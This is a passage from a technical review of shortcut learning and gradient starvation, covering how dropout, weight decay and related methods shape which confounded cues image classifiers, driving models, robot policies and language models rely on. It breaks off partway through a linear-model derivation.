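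*Gradient Starvation* trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on the "two moons" problem, in which the training points form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The network learned a curved boundary between the crescents, which requires both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now relied on the horizontal position alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points.

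Dropout did not bring the curved boundary back, and neither did weight decay, batch normalisation (which rescales the units' activity during training), longer training or a different optimiser. The researchers ran each method ten times, with new points and new starting weights, and plotted the average boundary, which could hide a few runs that behaved differently. The text does not give the drop rate. Crescents in the usual arrangement overlap along the other dimension, so the task is not quite a choice between two sufficient cues. In this task, dropout did not make the network use extra information that it could do without.

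Shah and colleagues used cues that were each sufficient to identify an input's class. Every input had 50 hidden properties. One was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. The values of the other 49 fell into seven bands that alternated between the classes, so using any of these "slab" cues took six thresholds. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 100 units. They were trained with dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, each combined with two strengths of weight decay.

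In every combination, shuffling all 49 slab cues left the score at 1.00, and shuffling the linear cue reduced it to about 0.50, which is chance level. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the outputs rank one class above the other. This measure is stricter than accuracy. For example, in the two-cue linear model with contributions of (0.6, 0.4), shuffling colour cuts accuracy to 50%, but the area under the curve is still about 0.83. A score of 0.50 therefore makes even a minor contribution from the slabs unlikely.

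The networks were able to learn the slab cues, because they reached full accuracy on the slabs when the data had no linear cue. In another experiment, without dropout, networks ignored the slab cues even though this lowered their accuracy. The linear cue could classify only 95% of examples, while each slab cue could classify all of them. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, and the best networks still relied on the linear cue alone and stayed at about 95% accuracy on new examples.

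Image classifiers behaved the same way when each image showed a handwritten digit beside a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Shuffling the photographs did not change the score, but shuffling the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.52 in four standard architectures. One of them, GoogLeNet, classified 95.4% of the photographs correctly when trained on photographs alone. However, the dropout scores come only from the synthetic inputs.

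### How one cue starves another

A small example shows why an easy cue can block a harder one under logistic loss. Suppose colour reaches the output through one weight that starts at zero. Shape passes through two weights in succession, both starting at 0.01, as a rough stand-in for a cue that the network has to build. The colour weight grows at a rate of 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the total score. Each shape weight grows at that rate multiplied by the other shape weight, so at first it grows a hundred times more slowly.

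If both scales are 1 and the steps are small, each shape weight equals 0.01e^c throughout training, where c is colour's contribution. When c reaches 2.2, the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and shape contributes only 0.008. Without colour, shape would have contributed about 1 by then. From then on the model learns both cues slowly, because the shared factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 and continues to fall.

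The table gives the number of training steps, at a learning rate of 0.1, needed for shape's contribution to reach 1. The dropout rows use the average gradient and assume that dropout removes each cue independently.

| Training | Colour scale 1 | Colour scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 99 | 99 |
| Both cues, no dropout | 1,500 | 500 million |
| Both cues, input dropout at 0.1 | at most about 1,000 | at most about 1,000 |
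| Both cues, input dropout at 0.5 | at most about 220 | at most about 220 |

Doubling the scale of colour makes the delay in learning shape permanent for practical purposes. The network's response to shape still grows in theory, but the training signal it needs fades exponentially as colour's score rises. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* proves, for a simplified network, that the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time, so training for longer helps very little. That paper described starvation as frequent features blocking rarer ones that are just as informative. Perfectly confounded cues are equally frequent, so here the cue that is learned more slowly starves.

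*Gradient Starvation* proves that starvation also occurs in networks whose output is approximately linear in their weights, when the same examples contain two features and one is stronger. As a remedy, it proposes replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared output. A network can reduce its loss on an example either by making more confident predictions from a feature it already uses or by learning a new feature, and the penalty discourages the first. With this penalty, the network did learn a curved boundary on the two moons.

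The same penalty would not favour any particular balance between colour and shape in the linear model, because the output depends only on c₁ + c₂. It works on the moons because the points differ from one another. A straight boundary gives higher scores to points farther from it, but the penalised loss is lowest when all the scores are similar, which requires using the second dimension.

Starvation can also occur without the logistic loss. Shah and colleagues prove that a version of it occurs with the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's score reaches 1. Their network had one hidden layer and received a linear cue, a three-band slab cue and many irrelevant inputs. After training, its weights on the linear cue were larger than its weights on the slab cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

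LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that an easy cue can suppress the learning of a harder one in a two-layer network with both layers trained under logistic loss. The correct label was the XOR of two binary inputs (whether they differed), and a third input matched the label on nearly every example. The third input's influence grew exponentially early in training. The network's confident predictions then suppressed the learning of XOR, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR if the third input were uninformative. By the end of training, the network was right on almost every example where the third input matched the label and wrong on almost every example where it did not.

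### Why dropout had so little effect

According to the table, dropout should have prevented starvation, but it did not in either experiment. The drop rate may have been too low. Dropout may have acted on hidden units, which does not remove a cue. Or the harder cue may have needed features that the network had not yet built, so dropout had nothing to strengthen.

The low drop rate, 0.10 rather than the usual 0.5, is a poor explanation by itself, because even 0.10 would have given the network a steady signal to learn the harder cue if dropout had removed the cues separately. However, a slab cue is harder to learn than a path of two weights, so the table's step counts do not apply to it.

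Where dropout acts matters more than its rate. Neither paper's description specifies the layers, but dropout in networks like these usually acts on hidden units. There, spreading one cue across several units lowers the dropout penalty as much as adding a second cue does. If 100 hidden units contribute equally to a colour score of 4, the factor that multiplies the gradient for shape is 0.018 without dropout. By a normal approximation, this factor stays at 0.018 with a dropout rate of 0.1 and rises to 0.019 with a rate of 0.5, because some colour units almost always survive. If dropout did act on hidden units, a much higher rate would hardly have changed the result.

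Input dropout might not have worked in the experiment by Shah and colleagues either. They rotated the data at random before training, so each of the network's 50 inputs was a mixture of all 50 cues. Dropping one input would have weakened every cue a little instead of removing one.

Runs without dropout provide direct evidence that the cues a network uses depend on which features it has already learned. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slab cues alone, mixed its weights with random ones, and then trained from that mixture on data that also contained the linear cue. If at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the linear cue. If more than half came from the slab network, it still relied somewhat on the slabs, though considerably less than before. Even when training started from the unmixed slab network, the network came to rely partly on the linear cue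 and so used both.

So a network can keep a harder cue that it already has, even though it does not learn one while an easier cue is available. These experiments cannot separate the effect of the drop rate from that of its placement, because all reported rates are 0.10 or less and nobody compared placements. The calculation with 100 units suggests that placement matters more, but this is only a prediction.

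### Does the random seed pick the cue?

Scimeca and colleagues found little sign that a network's starting weights decide which cue it uses. If they did, training from different random seeds would produce some networks that follow colour and others that follow shape. The researchers drew simple figures on a black background, in three classes for which colour, shape, size and orientation always indicated the same class. They trained a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. Then they tested them on all combinations of the four properties and measured how often the predicted class matched each property.

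Colour scored close to 100% in all three architectures. In the feedforward network and the transformer, the other cues scored 33%, the chance level for three classes. The ResNet's results were slightly less extreme, and it also used size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of confounded cues, size became dominant. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, but these differences were much smaller.

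Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by each cue's complexity, which they estimated from the size of the smallest ResNet that could fit the training labels using only that cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) links a similar preference to training time. Its networks took far longer to learn symbols, the more abstract cue, than any of the alternatives. The paper suggests that the two solutions fit equally well and that training ends at the one reached in fewer steps.

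The random seed matters when the cues are equally easy to learn. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which every cue was a five-band slab, and networks with different seeds relied on different slabs. With a small training set, each network was right on about 75% of new examples, and combining the predictions of ten networks raised this by about 20 percentage points. When the data also contained an easier but unreliable linear cue, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so combining them did not improve accuracy. Training several networks from different seeds therefore helps to use several cues only if no cue is much easier than the rest.

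Solutions based on the harder cues exist, but training from random weights rarely finds them. Scimeca and colleagues produced some by training networks on images in which only one property predicted the label. They then disturbed the weights and retrained each network on the confounded images. Networks that had used shape kept using it after small disturbances, but larger ones gradually shifted them to colour. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances.

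This suggests that weight noise strong enough to push a network out of a shape solution would probably leave it with colour. But the researchers disturbed the weights once and then trained normally, whereas weight noise acts at every step. They also found that the loss rose more gently along random directions around the colour solutions than around the shape solutions. If colour solutions are flatter in general, label noise and small weight noise could strengthen the preference for colour. In the separate-path model, by contrast, the flattest solution relied more on the cue with the smaller scale. The two results need not conflict, because complexity and scale are different properties, but flatness does not always favour the neglected cue.

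In another experiment, Scimeca and colleagues connected networks that relied on colour to networks that relied on other cues, using paths along which the training loss stayed near zero. The predictions usually switched from one cue to the other over a short stretch of the path. Predicted classes can switch suddenly even when a model's reliance on each cue changes gradually, so this result doesn't show that networks that use both cues are rare. For example, if the linear model moves steadily from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the class it predicts for a red square switches suddenly at (0.5, 0.5), although every model between the two ends uses both cues.

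### When a few training examples disagree

Networks did learn the harder cue in several experiments, but the cues sometimes disagreed in the training data. In the 2019 study of abstract cues, networks began to use the high-level cue as well after the researchers added false patterns to the low-level cue.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's work indicates how much a few disagreements between the cues can matter. In a simplified model of one neuron, the easy cue is wrong on a share λ of the training examples. Its score settles at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), because a higher score would increase the loss on those examples more than it reduced the loss on the rest. XOR's influence then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ. If its weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the easy cue after about 13 units of training time when λ is 10%, 59 units when λ is 1%, and 404 units when λ is 0.1%. The time grows without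 limit as λ approaches zero.

Their simulations of a full network, with 100 inputs and ten neurons, followed the same pattern. When the data contained enough exceptions, the network learned XOR in some neurons and kept the easy cue in others.

The effect of large learning rates also seems to depend on training examples in which the cues conflict. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on data with an easy but unreliable cue and a harder, fully reliable one. The two cues conflicted in 2.5% or 10% of the training examples in most of the main experiments. In several kinds of network, higher learning rates consistently improved accuracy on test data in which the easy cue was no longer informative, up to the point where training became unstable.

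Their explanation is that large steps quickly make a network very confident in the easy cue, so its mistakes on the conflicting examples produce a very large loss. The arithmetic of the logistic loss supports this. Suppose 2.5% of examples conflict and the network relies only on the easy cue. The conflicting examples account for about 30% of the total loss if the cue gives a score of 2, and 99.8% if it gives a score of 8. In the experiments, accuracy on the balanced test data closely tracked the largest share of the loss that the conflicting examples reached during training.

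This mechanism cannot operate when the cues always agree, because it needs examples in which they conflict. The label-noise effect of large steps that Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed does not need such examples. In their main comparison, Barsbey and colleagues tested large learning rates against other methods, including weight penalties and an optimiser that seeks flat solutions, but not dropout. Large learning rates matched or beat these alternatives on a combination of robustness, use of the reliable cue and how well the network could be compressed.

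Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a more reliable shortcut can help a network learn the intended rule. They trained small transformers to report whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on 2,048 examples in which it was always wrong. The table shows the share of 30 seeds for which the model reached 100% accuracy on this test at any check during training.

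| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang attribute the improvement in the larger model to saturation of the shortcut. Once the model confidently gets most examples right, those examples produce almost no gradient, and the exceptions dominate the updates. When the shortcut was correct 90% of the time, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as that from the other examples in the larger model at the end of training. It was also about nine times as large in the smaller model, which kept using the shortcut, so a dominant gradient isn't enough to produce the improvement. They describe this evidence as correlational. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 larger models reached 100%, but 15 of those later fell back almost to relying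 on the shortcut.

The trend in the table does not extend to a shortcut that is always correct. At 90%, about 1,600 of the 16,384 training examples still contradict the shortcut. Saturation helps here because these exceptions dominate the gradient once the network fits the other examples. At 100%, there are no exceptions, so saturation removes the gradient needed to learn the other cue, a problem called gradient starvation. Input dropout could restore some of that gradient if it removed the easy cue from some examples.

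### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies compares placements of dropout on perfectly confounded cues, or trains networks on such cues with weight noise or label noise and then runs a conflict test. A suitable experiment could present colour as a plain patch and shape as a grey outline, in separate parts of the input. Dropout could remove a whole cue, random pixels or hidden units, at rates from 0 to 0.5. Weight noise and label noise would each need testing at several strengths, and every condition would need at least ten seeds. Half of the networks would start from random weights and the other half from the weights of a network trained only on outlines.

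If the earlier failures came from where dropout was applied, removing whole cues should lead the network to use both even at a rate of 0.1, whereas hidden-unit dropout should have little effect even at 0.5. If the drop rate was the problem, hidden-unit dropout should begin to work as its rate rises. If the network had not learned the harder feature, hidden-unit dropout should fail in networks trained from random weights but help preserve the outline cue in networks that start with it. Further runs with conflicting examples added to 1% of the training data would show whether noise has any effect beyond that of a few exceptions.

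The main score should be the network's raw output on images where the patch and the outline indicate different classes. It should be reported separately for each seed, because an average near zero could come from networks that all use both cues or from a mixture in which half rely on colour and half on shape.

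## Dropout in fine-tuning and in systems with several inputs

Dropout should have more influence on which cues a network uses when the network already has features for both. Fine-tuning often starts from such a network, because it takes a model trained on a large general data set and trains it further on a smaller one. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers while dropping about 90% of the units in the last layer before the classifier.

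### Fine-tuning with 90% dropout

Zhang and Bottou call a feature strongly relevant if it lowers the training error even when the network has all its other features. A weakly relevant feature lowers the error only when some of the others are absent. If colour and shape always agree, both are only weakly relevant, because adding either one to a network that already uses the other does not improve its training performance. Ordinary training tends to keep only strongly relevant features, although performance on new data may depend on a weakly relevant one.

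Dropout makes weakly relevant features useful during training because it hides random subsets of the others. In a wide layer, this requires a very high drop rate. If ten units carry colour, a 50% rate removes all ten in only 0.1% of draws, while a 90% rate does so in 35%. In those draws, the network has to rely on something else. Dropout's penalty under squared error also grows with the drop rate. Using 1,000 equal units instead of 500 lowers the expected loss by about 0.009 at a 90% rate, roughly nine times as much as at 50%.

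The experiments used ResNet50, which has 25 million weights, and ViT-L, a vision transformer with 304 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Both also have connections that carry every block's output directly to the last layer, so dropout on that layer alone affects features from the whole depth of the network.

Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned these networks on four data sets of 9,991 to 24,788 images each. Every data set has four domains containing the same classes. In PACS, for example, dogs and elephants appear as photographs in one domain and as simple sketches in another. The researchers trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, and repeated this with each domain as the test domain. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by accuracy on held-out images from the three training domains, so the test domain did not affect the choice. The table gives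 the average accuracy on the unseen domain, in per cent.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Weight averaging, one run | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| Ensemble, one run | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| Weight averaging, several runs | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Ensemble, several runs | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning with 90% dropout | 74.0 | 71.4 |

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, and weight averaging merges their weights into one network. The networks came from different points in one training run or from the ends of several runs. Dropout beat both methods on average and improved on ordinary fine-tuning in seven of the eight combinations of network and data set. The exception was ViT-L on Office Home, a data set of household objects, where accuracy stayed at 74.6%. Adding an ensemble to dropout raised ResNet50's average only slightly, to 74.6%.

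The exact drop rate made little difference to accuracy. ResNet50 averaged 73.3% at a conventional rate of 50% and 73.5% at 95%, so dropping 50% gave about two thirds of the improvement at 95%.

The network's initial weights mattered much more. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet50 from random weights on VLCS, one of the four data sets, the best drop rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. The gain also depended on the method of pretraining. The ResNet50 in the table was pretrained on heavily altered photographs, some with patches erased or replaced by pieces of other pictures, and gained 2.0 points from 90% dropout. Another ResNet50, pretrained on the same photographs with simpler alterations, gained only 0.6 points. Its accuracy with dropout was 70.6%, below the 72.0% that the first network achieved without dropout.

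These results fit the earlier calculation for hidden units that barely change during training, in which dropout spreads the output over every unit that already predicts the answer. Dropout cannot strengthen a shape feature that the network lacks. Learning one requires coordinated changes to many weights, and a drop rate of 90% makes the training signal for those changes much noisier.

Fine-tuning seems to leave the features largely unchanged. Zhang and Bottou describe it as nearly linear, meaning that the output changes almost in proportion to the weights. If so, averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks should work about as well as averaging their outputs. In the table, the two methods never differ by more than 0.2 points.

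The evidence that dropout spreads reliance over existing features is indirect. Very noisy training is slow, which alone could explain why it failed when started from random weights. Zhang and Bottou also inferred that the more varied pretraining had produced a richer set of features, but they did not count the features in either network.

Accuracy on an unseen domain also cannot show which cues a network relies on. Suppose the new domain consists of colourless sketches. A network that moved from using only colour, (1, 0), to using both cues equally, (0.5, 0.5), would do better on them, but so would one that moved to (0, 1) and ignored colour. A network could also improve by detecting the same single cue more reliably. Only a conflict test could distinguish these cases. The three training domains differ in style, which probably makes some cues disagree in the training data, so these experiments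 do not test perfect confounding.

### Features that one training run leaves out

Fine-tuning can use only the features that the network learned in pretraining, and a single training run may miss many useful ones. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They then concatenated the networks' last-layer features and trained a linear classifier on them for a new task.

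Ten ResNet50s joined in this way correctly classified 49.7% of the images in iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. One ResNet50 scored 37.9%, and a single wider network with more weights than the ten combined scored 38.7%. On ImageNet, where all of them had trained, the ten networks and the wider one scored almost the same, 78.4% and 78.5%, so the extra features helped mainly on the new task.

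A larger network does not automatically learn these features. When Zhang and Bottou trained four ResNet50s as one network, accuracy on iNaturalist was 41.9%, compared with 46.6% for four trained separately. The jointly trained networks relied almost entirely on one component. When tested separately, their components differed in ImageNet accuracy by as much as 73 percentage points. This resembles gradient starvation, but between whole components instead of cues.

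Zhang and Bottou's explanation is that training does not favor keeping a feature that adds nothing to the others on the training data, even if that feature would help a great deal on data where the cues disagree.

They also found that weight decay can remove useful features. A ResNet18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 reached 94.9% accuracy with slight weight decay and 91.4% without it. But when a linear classifier used the network's features to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes, accuracy was 29.2% with weight decay and 49.7% without it. In the linear model of colour and shape, a penalty on squared weights made the model use both cues. In a deep network, the penalty also shrinks the weights that build the features, and features that seem redundant on the training data may disappear.

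Some features may even appear during a run and then disappear. In tests with one or five examples of each new class, joining five snapshots from a single run worked about as well as joining five separately trained networks. Zhang and Bottou conclude that training produces varied features but doesn't accumulate them.

A single network averaged 66.6% accuracy on tumour images from a hospital left out of training, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Joining 20 networks raised the average to 76.5% and cut the standard deviation to 0.5. Bonsai, an earlier method that reweights the training examples to stop later networks from reusing the same features, reached 78.2%. So deliberately blocking features already learned can work better than relying on different random seeds to find new ones.

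### Training separate models on separate cues

If the cues are known, a designer can train one model on each and average the models. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) applied this method, called feature bagging, to language processing in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*. They wanted to prevent a few strong features from taking so much weight that the model barely learned to use weaker ones, even when the weaker features together were just as informative.

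One example comes from Dean Pomerleau's work on self-driving vehicles in the 1990s. A neural network learned to steer along a dirt road that always had a ditch on the right. When the vehicle turned round and the ditch was on the left, the vehicle swerved from side to side. The network had based most of its steering on the ditch and had not learned how the faint edges of the road related to the correct direction.

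Feature bagging solves the two-cue linear problem. If one model is trained on colour alone and another on shape alone, each ends with a contribution of 1 from its own cue. Averaging the two models gives each cue a contribution of 0.5, whatever the scales of the cues.

Sutton and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which a model labels the words in a sentence. For the task of finding names, they gave one model features based on fragments of spelling and gave another features based on lists of known people, places and companies. Both also received basic features such as the word itself. The F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names found, rose from 85.45 for a single model with all the features to 86.61 for the combined model. For the task of marking noun phrases, F1 rose from 94.34 to 94.77.

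In these tests, combining the models amounted to a weighted average of their weights. The result was a model of the same kind, which ordinary training on all the features could in principle have produced but did not. The gains were small but statistically significant. However, the researchers did not remove features from the real test sentences, so these scores do not show whether the combined model would perform better if one kind of feature became unreliable.

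### Removing past motion from driving models

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. In driving, the car's recent motion is a strong cue to what the driver will do next, because speed and steering usually change gradually. The road ahead is another cue and is often the reason for the driver's actions.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, noted that a driving model might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car's past positions show that it has already begun to slow down. When the model drives, its own actions produce the past motion, so it would never start slowing down. To prevent this, they removed the past positions from half of the training examples and kept only the current one. In those examples, the model had to use other information, such as the stop sign.

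The final model behaved correctly in all 20 simulated scenarios with stop signs and in 20 versions without them, so its stopping depended on the sign. But every model compared had trained with past motion removed from half the examples, so the experiments do not show how much this step contributed. The final model had also trained on disturbed trajectories and with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

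Later studies did compare models with and without such dropout, and the results were poor. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) applied dropout to past observations in six simulated control tasks. Average reward was lower with dropout in five of them, falling from 592 to 283 for a two-legged walker. According to the paper, the method had originally dealt with a cue held in a single input, whereas here the previous action could be inferred from many inputs together. Dropout also removed useful information, because the model needed past observations to infer how fast the simulated body was moving.

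*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) tested a drop rate of 0.5 on past camera frames in a driving simulator. In dense traffic in the training town, the model averaged 35.6 successful drives with dropout and 34.1 without, and this difference is well within the variation between training runs. If dropout removes each of six past frames independently at this rate, at least one survives in 98% of draws, and one may be enough to reveal how the car was moving. Bansal and colleagues removed the whole trail of past positions at once, which eliminates that cue much more thoroughly.

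### Robot policies trained with missing inputs

A robot policy (the model that chooses the robot's movements) often receives camera images and the robot's own state, such as the position of its arm. In recorded demonstrations, the state can predict the next movement well because an arm in a given position is often at the same stage of the same task. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which policies relied on the state and made little use of the camera images.

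Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SLA*, removed all the state information from a random share of training examples and left the images and instructions intact. They tested the resulting policies on 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 100 trials per task in scenes like those in the demonstrations and another 100 in randomly varied scenes.

| Share of training examples without robot state | Success in familiar scenes | Success in varied scenes |
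|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5% | 20.7% |
| 25% | 86.0% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 41.3% |
| 75% | 72.1% | 51.6% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 50.9% |

In varied scenes, the policy that never received the state during this training did much better than the one that always received it, so the second policy had apparently underused useful information in the images. The policy trained at 25% did better still, which suggests that it benefited from both inputs. However, success falls sharply between 25% and 50% and then partly recovers, and the table gives only one figure for each rate, so it doesn't show how much success would vary between training runs. Success rates also measure reliance on each input only indirectly.

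*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) proposes removing the robot's state from the policy's inputs. On real robots, this raised average success from 0% to 85% in tests that changed heights and from 6% to 64% in tests that changed horizontal positions. The policy then has to rely on vision, so the method needs wide-angle wrist cameras that show everything relevant to the task. It also needs relative movement commands.

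*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) measures reliance more directly, in policies trained with noisy readings of an object's position. Because demonstrators steer towards the object, the robot's own state also indicates where the object is. Malili found that policies give the position reading a weight of V/(V + s²), where s² is the variance of the reading's noise and V is the variance of the error when estimating the position from the robot's state. The two sources get equal weight when these variances are equal, and the reading's weight falls to a quarter when s² is three times V.

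Using a single measurement of V, this formula predicted ten further measurements with an average error of 0.025. Noise on one cue can therefore shift a policy's reliance to the other by a predictable amount. However, each cue has its own errors, so the two disagree slightly and the policy is choosing between two imperfect sources. In use, when the position reading had a constant error, all 15 policies that passed preset checks followed that reading more than the formula would suggest. As a robot moves towards the wrong place, its own state also begins to reflect the error, so the two cues are no longer independent.

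Modality dropout removes an entire type of input, such as vision or language. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) used it to train a policy that controlled a real two-armed robot using images, instructions and motor currents. At each training step, they used the policy's attention weights, which determine how much each input feeds into its internal calculations, to estimate which input it relied on most. They then removed that input from some of the examples. They also added a term to the loss to encourage the policy to spread its attention evenly.

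The robot attempted six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel, five times each. With all inputs available, the ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts and the policy trained with targeted dropout in 15. The researchers then blanked out all the images with a probability of 10% each time the policy planned a short sequence of movements. The ordinary policy succeeded twice, and the policy trained with targeted dropout again succeeded 15 times.

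The policy trained with the missing input chosen at random succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts, even with all inputs present, and ended training with 95% of its attention on vision. But its training also lacked the term that evened out attention, so the comparison does not show how much the random choice mattered. In the targeted version, that term had already reduced vision's share of attention to 37% before dropout began. The share fell to 19% during dropout and returned to 37% by the end of training. Dropout therefore had no lasting effect on the balance of attention, although it may have taught the policy to act without images.

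The test also removed images the same way training did, which favours the policy trained with dropout however much it relies on vision. Each task was attempted only five times, so results for individual tasks are unreliable, but the policy with targeted dropout never closed the zipper, while the ordinary policy closed it three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may have made precise grasping harder.

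### Knowing the cue in advance

Designers can remove a cue on purpose only if they know that it exists and which inputs carry it. Sutton and colleagues chose their groups of features by hand, from experience with the data. Bansal and colleagues could remove past motion because it had its own channel in the input. Targeted modality dropout chooses the dominant input automatically, but only from a list that the designers provide.

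Removing a whole type of input also doesn't help when it contains both cues. A camera image contains both the colour and the shape of a red triangle, so dropping the image removes both. A designer could instead turn some training images grey, leaving shape as the only cue, but this requires knowing beforehand that the network might rely on colour. If nobody has noticed a cue, like the ditch beside Pomerleau's road, the designer has no obvious input to remove.

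The designer also needs to know whether the remaining inputs are sufficient. If a policy needs past frames to judge speed, training it without them may teach it to guess. Random dropout doesn't require the designer to identify cues, but it may never remove a cue that many inputs carry.

### Dropout in language models

Large language models are often trained without dropout. The usual rate fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5 (2018 and 2019), and the developers of the first LLaMA models (2023) reported none. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether this change was justified. They trained BERT-base and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion weights) at drop rates from 0 to 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout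 only in the first 35% of training was also worse than using none.

This is probably because these models see each piece of text only once during pretraining, so they have little opportunity to overfit. Liu and colleagues also tried two methods of editing individual facts stored in the BERT models, and one worked better on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout had led the other models to store several independent copies of each fact, but they did not look for the copies directly.

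Dropout becomes useful again when a model sees the same text many times. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes repeated training on high-quality text as common, because new text of that kind is running short. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested dropout as one of several remedies for overfitting to repeated data, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) listed tuned dropout among the remedies already proposed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a study in which a model with 600 million weights benefited from strong weight decay combined with a drop rate of 0.1.

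Dropout has a clearer purpose in fine-tuning, which often involves repeated passes over a small data set. Liu and colleagues used dropout when fine-tuning all their BERT models, including those pretrained without it, and set the rate to 0.15 for one of the two tasks. These studies do not show what the developers of the largest commercial models do in pretraining or fine-tuning.

Dropout on hidden units at rates of 0.1 to 0.15 would probably have little effect on which of two cues a language model uses. Even if only three units carry a cue, a rate of 0.1 removes all of them in one draw in a thousand. Zhang and Bottou expect much higher rates to suit large pretrained models, which contain many features, but their experiments covered only image classifiers. Removing words from the input could delete a cue that depends on a single word, but would usually leave a cue that appears throughout the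 text, such as formal style.

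## What happens when the cues stop agreeing

After training, a network may receive inputs that lack one of its cues or in which the two cues point to different classes. A hedging model and a committed model can behave very differently on these inputs, even if they gave identical answers on every training image. Which model does better depends on how the inputs have changed.

### One cue missing, wrong or reversed

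Under squared error with input dropout at a rate of 0.5, colour and shape each contribute 1/3 to the output of the best linear model that uses both. In the best models that use only one cue, that cue contributes 1/2. The table gives each model's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive number means a correct answer and zero means a random guess.

| Input | Both cues | Colour only | Shape only |
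|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues correct | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Colour missing | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shape missing | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Colour wrong | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shape wrong | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

When one cue is missing, the hedging model still classifies the image correctly from the other, while a committed model is at chance if it has lost the cue it uses. Zhang and Bottou describe the same problem with n features that each predict the label perfectly. If five of ten features vanish at random, a model that uses one feature loses it half the time, but a model that uses all ten always has five left. They treat dropout, L2 regularisation and feature bagging as equivalent remedies in this linear case. When the cues have unequal scales, the three methods split the contributions differently, but a model in which both cues contribute positively still classifies correctly after losing either one.

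When the cues conflict, the hedging model's output is zero, so it can only guess. If each cue is equally likely to be wrong, all three models are right half the time. The hedging model still has a lower average squared error, 1 against 1.25, because a committed model's output is as large when it is wrong as when it is right.

A harsher test is to reverse the colours consistently after training, so that every triangle is blue and every square is red, while shape still defines the correct class. The colour model is then wrong on every image, the shape model is right on every image, and the hedging model is right on half. The result of committing to one cue therefore depends on which cue it is, and hedging gives the average of the two possible results.

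The exact tie occurs only with two cues. With three cues that always agreed in training, dropout at 0.5 gives each a contribution of 1/4. If one of them then reverses, the output falls from 3/4 to 1/4 but keeps the correct sign.

### When one cue is less reliable

Hedging has a cost if one cue was better than the other all along. Suppose cue A always matches the label, while cue B matches it on 95% of training examples and contradicts it on the other 5%. Both have a scale of 1. Multiplied by the label, B averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the contributions are a and b, the expected squared error with dropout's penalty is

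(1 − a)² − 1.8(1 − a)b + b² + λ(a² + b²).

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

(1 + λ)a + 0.9b = 1 and 0.9a + (1 + λ)b = 0.9.

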